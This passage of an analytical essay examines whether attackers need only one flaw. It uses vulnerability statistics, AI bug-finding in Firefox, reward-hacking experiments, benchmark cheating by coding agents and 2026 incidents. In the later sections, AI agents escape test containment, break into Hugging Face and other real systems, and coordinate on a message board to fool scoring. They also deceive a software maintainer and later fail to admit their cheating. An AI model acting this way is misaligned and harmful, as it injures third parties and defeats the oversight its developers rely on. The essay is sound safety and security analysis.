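Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one attack in circulation may sometimes be better than updating the software, which can be expensive and disruptive. This is sensible against an attacker who will move on to other machines, but it would be risky against an agent that stays on the same system and tries the next flaw.

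### Unused does not mean unusable

Both sides of the dispute would expect attackers to use few flaws, so a low rate of use doesn't measure how many would work. Old vulnerabilities are the clearest evidence that some unused flaws are usable. VulnCheck counted 148 vulnerabilities that had been public for over a year. All of them would have been classed as unused during that year, and then attackers used them. Circumstances may have changed in some cases, for instance if somebody published an exploit. Cyentia also found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities more than ten years old, and that a third of exploitation activity periodically stops. Whether a vulnerability is being used at any one moment is therefore a poor guide to whether it works, though these data don't show what fraction of the remaining unused vulnerabilities would work too.

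In the criminal market Allodi studied, a new exploit for a given company's software typically appeared about six months after the previous one. Yet in the Symantec data, attackers relied on the same vulnerabilities for two years or more. Many attackers apparently could have bought a newer exploit but did not.

Data on what attackers do after a flaw is fixed would be more decisive. Aspen Digital, part of the US think tank the Aspen Institute, has collected figures suggesting that they switch to other flaws. The time companies took to fix serious problems found in security tests fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024, and the time attackers took to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023. The number of zero-days in use rose from about 30 a year before 2021 to roughly 85 a year since. Aspen Digital argues that attackers would prefer to keep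 their old exploits, but better code and faster patching have forced them to find replacements.

If that is right, each side of the dispute is partly correct. Attackers who lost their usual flaws found others they could use. But the replacements cost more and didn't last as long, and Gaynor thinks defenders can win this way without removing every flaw.

The evidence is indirect, however. Industry-wide trends don't show what any particular attacker did after a repair, and investigators may have become better at noticing zero-days. Garrity's newer figures are also mixed. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, but the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers used on or before publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

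Another test is the share of targets that attackers breach. If nearly every organisation that faced a determined attacker was breached, that would support weakest-link reasoning even if attackers used very few vulnerabilities. Cyentia comes closest to measuring this. Half of the exploited vulnerabilities never appeared in attacks on more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% of them were used against more than one organisation in ten.

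These figures count organisations with signs of exploitation, which may include failed attempts. Each figure also covers only one vulnerability, whereas an organisation's risk comes from all of them together. If ten vulnerabilities each reached a tenth of organisations independently, about 65% of organisations would face at least one of them.

Aspen Digital does report one relevant figure, from Veracode: the share of applications with at least one major flaw has fallen from more than three quarters in 2010 to less than half. If those flaws were scattered at random, the average number of major flaws per application would have fallen from over 1.4 to under 0.7. In the probability model, that is low enough that reducing the average further would substantially lower the risk. But Veracode counts only the flaws its tests recognise, and a capable agent may use others.

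### Would someone already have found the remaining flaws?

The flaws still left in important software may be worth exploiting, even though researchers, criminals and automated tools have searched it for years. Some finders keep a flaw secret for later use, and earlier searches may have missed much of the software. Some people argue instead that the remaining flaws must be nearly worthless, because someone would already have found any flaw that was easy to reach and worth using, and would have either fixed or exploited it.

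Firefox is a good test of that assumption, because its code is public and experts have examined it for more than two decades. In early 2026, Anthropic searched the code with its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that the search found 14 high-severity bugs and 90 less serious ones, and led to 22 CVE entries. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

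An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Recent fixes included bugs that were 15 and 20 years old.

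Two decades of searching had therefore left hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in the browser. As far as Mozilla knew, nobody was exploiting the 271. It rates vulnerabilities "critical" when they are already public or under attack, and it gave none of these that rating. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that the company had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, the bugs survived because experts had too little time to find them, and AI has made that kind of search much easier.

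It is less clear how many of the 271 an attacker could have used. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out. It rates bugs by the type of crash they cause and assumes that someone could exploit the serious ones with enough effort. A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox. The browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so attackers normally have to combine several exploits. Some of the bugs found with AI would let an attacker escape the sandbox, but only after taking control inside it.

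Mozilla also saw its layered defences work. In recent years, researchers had reported several sandbox escapes that relied on the same kind of weakness. Mozilla changed the browser's design to remove that weakness, and later saw in its logs that the AI models had repeatedly tried this kind of escape and failed. Anderson proposed this sort of improvement, which removes a whole class of bugs at once.

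The claim that earlier searchers would already have found the remaining vulnerabilities was wrong for Firefox. The narrower claim that complete attacks are much rarer than individual vulnerabilities may still be true, but it is uncertain. The sample of bug reports that Mozilla made public includes serious bugs both inside the sandbox and in the barrier around it, and a skilled attacker might have been able to combine them.

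### Whether Firefox's defects will run out

Mozilla concludes optimistically that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. It argues that making bugs easier to find reduces the advantage attackers get from needing only one. Its confidence rests partly on Firefox's modular design, which lets people reason about whether each part is correct. It warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its bugs could become more complex too.

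Even if the number of vulnerabilities is finite, the attacker in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can keep a high chance of success until the defender has found nearly all of them. In practice, developers also keep adding more. Two weeks after its announcement, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the latent bugs in Firefox.

People were still finding browser flaws in the autumn. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* that the bugs fixed in the two browsers at the start of September included critical and high-severity ones. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), from October, begins with 20 high-severity vulnerabilities. People outside Mozilla reported 11 of them, including six from a researcher at OpenAI. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that many recent releases had contained more security fixes than before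 and that Mozilla was still using AI to find bugs.

The reports from outsiders suggest that different searchers were still finding different bugs, even after Mozilla's intensive search. But these figures don't show whether the number of undiscovered bugs is falling. Braun and Kerschbaumer give no monthly total to compare with April's 423, and Mozilla's lists are hard to compare over time because it changed how it publishes entries. The age of newly discovered bugs would be more informative. If nearly all of them were in recently written code, Mozilla would have good reason to think it had found almost all the old ones.

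Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can fix vulnerabilities and get the fixes to users quickly. Mozilla is unusually well placed to do this. More than 100 people contributed code to its repair effort, and it has released updates on a faster schedule since September. It also keeps the details of security bugs private until most users have the fix, so that attackers cannot use them against people who have not yet updated.

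Many organisations fix flaws much more slowly. Aspen Digital cites Veracode data in which half of security bugs remain unfixed after 243 days. The share of applications with known flaws left unfixed for more than a year has risen from 42% to 49%. Half of the vulnerabilities in Garrity's count came under attack within 80 days of publication. The figures cover different software, but they suggest that attacks often begin long before slower organisations fix the flaws. CISA now recommends fixing some of the most dangerous vulnerabilities within three days.

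Defenders also need to search for flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but The Next Web reports that unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day the company announced Project Glasswing.

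## Experiments in simulators and with AI agents

Most field data describe human attackers who can choose among many targets. Experiments are closer to the shipping example, because researchers give an agent one task and record what it does. Some of the earliest evidence came from researchers who were trying to produce useful designs and accidentally got exploits.

### A perfect landing

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard they brake. It has to stop the plane quickly without damaging it or hurting the pilot. Feldt used digital evolution, in which a computer scores many variants of a design in a simulator, copies the best ones with random changes and repeats the process. He expected to need many generations.

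*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt suspected a mistake, found none in the evolutionary program and turned to the physics simulator. A computer stores each number in a limited amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. The successful controllers produced such a large force that the simulator's calculation overflowed and sometimes gave a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, so the simulator gave a perfect score to what would have been a disastrous landing.

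The rest of the simulator may have been excellent. One faulty calculation was enough, because it fed directly into the score.

The search also had advantages it would not have had on a ship. A failed landing used only a little computing time. The simulator restored the plane and cable after every attempt, and nobody watched individual attempts or could have stopped the search after a suspicious one. A search with unlimited retries and no detection will eventually find even a very rare trick.

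But Feldt noticed the exploit when he first looked at the results. This supports the view that detection protects systems even when a usable flaw exists. However, he noticed because the scores were too good to believe, and he might have accepted a controller that used the same bug to gain a few per cent.

### What happened after repairs

Simulator researchers have often repaired the flaw in use and then seen whether the search found another, usually without setting out to test this.

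In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped high, and scored them on the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and got creatures that toppled over head first and swung their feet into the air. In another case, a team looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next solution broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

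Other repairs worked. For example, Karl Sims fixed bugs that had let his virtual creatures swim and jump with energy from nowhere, and the creatures eventually evolved realistic ways of moving. Sims seems to have removed the flaws that mattered for his task, whereas the carbon model had at least two usable flaws.

A search process can also find ways to get past monitoring. To stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop reproducing when they received them, so they passed the test and reproduced faster outside it. Making the test more realistic helped, but the problem ended only when he tracked reproduction in the main population. Selection over many generations lowered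 the detection rate without the organisms being aware of the test, whereas most of the calculations in earlier sections hold that rate constant.

These cases don't show how often simulators are exploited. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

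Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied exploitation more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They then trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on a "true" reward representing what the designer wanted. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the smallest.

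For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, that score fell suddenly at a certain level of capability.

One of the four involved cars joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller agents let their cars join, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the ones waiting, but it also raised the average journey time, because the waiting cars were stuck.

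This supports the claim by Krakovna and colleagues that a better learning algorithm may find a solution that a poorer one would miss. The reward had the same flaw throughout, but only a sufficiently capable agent could exploit it. A company that tested a small agent on this task would have had little warning of what a larger one would do. Checking that the flawed reward usually agreed with the true one would not have helped much either, since Pan and colleagues found the two strongly correlated in most cases.

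More capability didn't always cause harm. In the Atari game, larger agents flew better and scored well on both rewards, though some agents exploited a simulator bug that kept the plane from moving. The researchers had chosen rewards with known flaws, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

### Coding tests with cheap exploits

Researchers had no way to tell the agents in these simulators that a trick was against the rules. With agents built on large language models, they can state the rule in words and measure how much difference that makes.

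In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests that check answers to existing programming tasks, so that the tests contradicted the written task descriptions. They told the agents to follow the descriptions. An agent could pass only by breaking that instruction, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. The agents had full access to the tests, so cheating took little effort.

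The rate of cheating varied widely between kinds of task. When the researchers changed one expected answer in each task, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved repairing real software projects, but on only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems. The effects of changing the instructions also varied widely. The following results are for tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

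| Change | Kind of task | GPT-5's cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Self-contained problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to report a faulty task to a human | Real software projects | 54% | 9% |

On the self-contained problems, the loosest instructions told the agent to pass all the tests without modifying them, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The strictest instructions almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5 but only reduced it to 33% for o3, another OpenAI model. On the software projects, they made little difference. An instruction that works on simple problems may therefore fail in the more complicated setting where a company uses the agent.

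The option to report a faulty task was far more effective for the OpenAI models, though much less so for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the economic model described earlier, an agent chooses between cheating and honest work, and on an impossible task it gains nothing from honest work. Reporting the problem gives it an acceptable alternative. Part of the drop in cheating may instead come from the experiment's setup, because Zhong and colleagues ended the run as soon as an agent reported a problem, so it had no further chance to cheat.

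Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy than when it was hard. This makes sense if the difficulty of cheating matters. Honest success was impossible in every case, but an agent had to understand less code to cheat on an easy task.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but in their results Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Developers can evidently make a model both more capable and less likely to cheat.

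Restricting access worked more reliably than instructions. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them avoided that loss but left some ways to cheat. Detection was less reliable: AI models that reviewed records of successful cheating caught 86% to 89% of cases on the self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on the software projects.

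These cheating rates come from tasks that nobody could solve honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often the same agents cheat on ordinary work. A test by METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, is more informative because its tasks had legitimate solutions. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

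In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
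| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. Other evidence suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors, so the largest estimate mainly reflects its success at getting credit for work it had not done. METR detected cheating in every run of several of the long tasks, so discarding the cheating attempts left no data for those tasks. This also fits the economic model, since honest success is least likely on the longest tasks.

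METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave far less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in observed cheating alone doesn't show whether agents are cheating less or their overseers are catching less of it.

### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

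The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run longer experiments in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. Its range The Last Ones represents a company network. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first successes, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts the following month, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten.

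If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30% chance of completing all of them would imply a 96% chance of completing each one, because 0.96 multiplied by itself 32 times is about 0.3. A 60% chance would imply about 98% per step. Small improvements in the reliability of each step therefore have a large effect on long attacks. Here, halving the failure rate per step from about 4% to 2% would roughly double the chance of success.

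The steps were probably not independent or equally difficult. With a constant 96% chance per step, the runs that failed would have completed about 12 steps on average. They completed about 18, which suggests that the early steps were easier and that agents got stuck on particular later ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If each milestone were one independent obstacle, the two versions' success rates would be 87% and 94% per milestone. Ten attempts per version are also too few, on their own, to establish that the later version was better. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with 26% to 88%.

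The test also gives almost no evidence about detection. AISI states that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for triggering security alerts. AISI described its ranges the same way in July. An agent could fail repeatedly at one step and still continue, so the 96% is its chance of eventually getting past a step, not of succeeding on the first try.

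Even modest detection could lower the agent's success rate considerably. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each of the 32 steps, a 60% success rate would fall to 12%, and a 30% rate to 6%.

AISI's experts had put the vulnerabilities there and arranged them in sequence, so a path through was known to exist. The result shows that a capable agent can follow a long goal-relevant path, but not how often real networks contain one.

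### A network with no planted route

AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, without deliberately including a route for an attacker. The security company SpecterOps helped with the design, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review it. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on its computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

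Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

These results are much better evidence for weakest-link reasoning than those from The Last Ones. Specialists had tried to build a secure network, and the models still found ways through it that nobody had planned. The change from no successes to complete success also resembles the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues observed. A company that had tested such a network only with GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that the network was safe from AI attackers.

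However, a configuration mistake let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login credentials. This weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened network from outside. The mistake is also a small example of the problem under study, since it remained after experts had designed and reviewed the network. AISI had turned off the models' usual safeguards, and some of the network's standard security features were off for technical reasons.

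The automated protection made Zero Energy more realistic than The Last Ones, but it had no human or AI security team to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

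Tests on real products give more mixed results, and an agent that completes every run on a simulated network can still fail against real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

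Experiments with active defenders are rarer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that adding AI defenders to the networks they studied reduced attackers' success but did not always prevent it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a clearer success on two robots, a humanoid and a lawn mower, where an AI defender contained attacks that fully compromised the undefended machines. Two robots are a very small sample, and Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, develops such defences. Neither experiment tested the Astra models against a skilled human security team, a test needed to judge how much detection helps against them.

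### Being able to use a flaw and being inclined to

In the network tests, people told the models to attack. The results measure ability, whereas an agent that cheats on ordinary work must also be inclined to do so. For one run in which a usable path exists,

chance of a successful exploit = chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries.

A weaker model that constantly tries to break into networks without permission may do damage whenever it meets an easy target, while a model that can break into every network does no such damage if it only tries when asked. This distinction between ability and inclination hardly arose in Feldt's experiment, because the evolutionary program kept whatever scored well.

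Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports figures from July in which every model AISI examined sometimes attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tests. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done.

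A more serious case arose later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber ranges. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

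Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. But the runs were not independent, and most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. One agent had left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. This breaks the assumption in Lohn's model of many attackers that they don't share what they learn.

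AISI thinks the task's difficulty contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope, much as in ImpossibleBench. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified the networks agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI also can't be certain that the agents knew they were affecting real people, so the results may overstate the agents' willingness to cause real harm.

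The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The team ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but it was relying on general network security monitoring that nobody had designed to watch the agents. The delay of up to three days was a long time for agents that could keep trying.

AISI found more such behaviour in September, this time entirely in simulation. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were again off. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that out-of-scope actions continued in a minority of cases even when the instructions made the limits explicit.

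In OpenAI's own test, the two models ranked in the opposite order. The company gave them difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they exceeded their authorised scope. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI left the less favourable independent results out of its launch announcement but included them in its longer technical document.

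| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, July | Attempting a prohibited or out-of-scope action | 12.6% | Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| AISI's runs with internet access, July | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 3% | Mythos 5: 21% |
| AISI's simulation, September | Completing an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
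| OpenAI's test, September | Exceeding the authorised scope | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misbehaviour ranges from 3% to 48%, depending on the task, the instructions and what the researchers count. A model therefore has no single rate to put into a formula.

Differences in ability could explain some of the disagreement about GPT-6 Astra. AISI's September figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. AISI would have observed the same results if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had each attempted attacks in 30% of runs, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding in 97% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%. In that case, GPT-6 Astra would be more dangerous but no more inclined to break the rules.

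That can't explain the zero in OpenAI's test, since the model never exceeded its scope there but did elsewhere. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of situation without becoming equally careful in others. If so, a good result on a familiar test is weak evidence about a flaw nobody has thought of yet. A developer can still reduce the number of usable flaws by making an agent less inclined to use them, but would need to test the agent in many unfamiliar settings to know how well this had worked.

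AISI responded to its own incident mainly by changing the agents' surroundings. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run and a review of how AISI designs them. The tighter limits make fewer flaws reachable, and the monitoring raises the detection rate. Neither requires AISI to know in advance which agents will misbehave. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its work around the start of October. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

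## Incidents of 2026

Besides AISI's runs with internet access, there were other cases in 2026 in which AI agents reached real systems without permission. Five questions about each of these cases help to test the two positions: whether one flaw was enough, what resources the attempt required, how long it took someone to notice, what stopped it, and whether anyone could undo the harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

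OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test asks an agent to build a working exploit for a vulnerability in other software. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to have no internet access, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown vulnerability in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used these credentials and vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's own systems to get into parts of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to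 9 July.

The agents needed more than one flaw because they had to get out of OpenAI's environment and then into Hugging Face's. Each company's defences had at least one usable flaw, which is enough for an attack to succeed under the model of layered defence.

Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 recorded actions in the attack failed. A human team might have given up, but the agents kept going, and OpenAI paid for the computing.

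Hugging Face noticed the intrusion after about two days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection earlier that week. If the company noticed only after most of the 17,600 actions, the detection rate was roughly 0.006% per action. The examples in earlier sections used 5%, at which 100 actions would have less than a 1% chance of all going unnoticed. A constant rate describes the incident poorly, however, because Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring raised the alarm by combining several signals, none of which may have looked serious alone.

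Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but much of the attack had already died down by then. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators it identified, ended at about the same time early on 12 July. METR does not know why.

Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but nobody can undo the copying of private code and data. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

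The agents could probably have done much more damage, since they had administrator-level access to part of the company's systems. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agents ran every destructive command to its cloud services only as a simulation. The harm stayed small partly because the agents made little effort to cause any.

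### Nine days to find the source

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported the incident to law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own network. The alert did not concern the attack on Hugging Face, but on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the attack. OpenAI, which was running the agents, learned of the attack a week later than Hugging Face did. It announced the link on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

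Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted missing several earlier signals. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

People received these signals, so the failure was mostly in how they responded. Similarly, an AI defender in a simulated company network spotted the attacker quickly but failed to stop it.

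OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the attack. In preliminary experiments, an AI reviewer of the kind it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The instructions and software used in its coding product also cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. These results support the view that ordinary monitoring makes many flaws unusable, but OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already knew about. Also, nobody stopped the test after the June alert, even though the alert had worked as intended.

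### What happened after a repair

Field data could not show whether attackers soon find another flaw after one is repaired, but OpenAI's report describes a case in which agents did. On 5 July, after an outage, the company discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. It took the service offline, and over two days it blocked the vulnerable routes and removed a shared login. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different vulnerability in the same service.

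This is strong evidence that an unused flaw can be usable. The agents had not used the second vulnerability while the first one worked, as the model of the work-averse attacker predicts, but they needed only about a day to switch to it after the first was repaired. An engineer who saw the repair succeed on 6 July might reasonably have thought the problem was over.

The agents also had some advantages. OpenAI's models had been probing this service since May, and one of them had trained while the earlier routes were open. Both vulnerabilities were in one product, which may have been unusually weak. The case does not show that agents would find a replacement as quickly in well-tested software.

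### Why the agents attacked

The agents had a strong reason to cheat because many of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. The economic model predicts this concentration on unsolved tasks.

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents METR counted on the board took part in the attack. They were only a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but they did not act independently. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, over 90% soon joined it. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined to help the group. Forlini had instead suggested in July that they might not have thought of their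 work as cheating.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR disagrees that this was their main motive. Many agents had already found a way to produce the required answers without doing the work, but they held back from using it because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

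As far as METR could tell, that check did not exist, and the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they broke into a company to look for a way past the check, and learned little that helped them.

An agent decides whether to exploit a flaw based on what it believes the flaw is worth, so it may attack even when the attack is not worth the trouble. Because the agents believed someone was checking, they looked for a more elaborate way to cheat rather than giving up, which did far more harm than the simple one would have.

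The limit on retries was also weaker than it looks, because a penalty that falls on one agent gives little protection if that agent is working for a group. An agent that crashed its own run got no second try, which should have discouraged risky experiments. But agents with little chance of passing volunteered for them so that others could learn from the results, sometimes after other agents had pressured them.

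OpenAI's review suggests that the behaviour came from earlier training. In one exercise, an agent copied an answer it was supposed to work out, and the automated training process rewarded the cheating before anyone checked. During a training run that helped produce the main model involved, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

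In these cases, a single mistake was enough to defeat the containment, and the models did not have to exploit anything to get out. They still needed weaknesses in the victims' systems, but Anthropic describes these as basic, such as poor passwords.

The three models behaved differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it continued anyway. It gained access to several hundred rows of live data.
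- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

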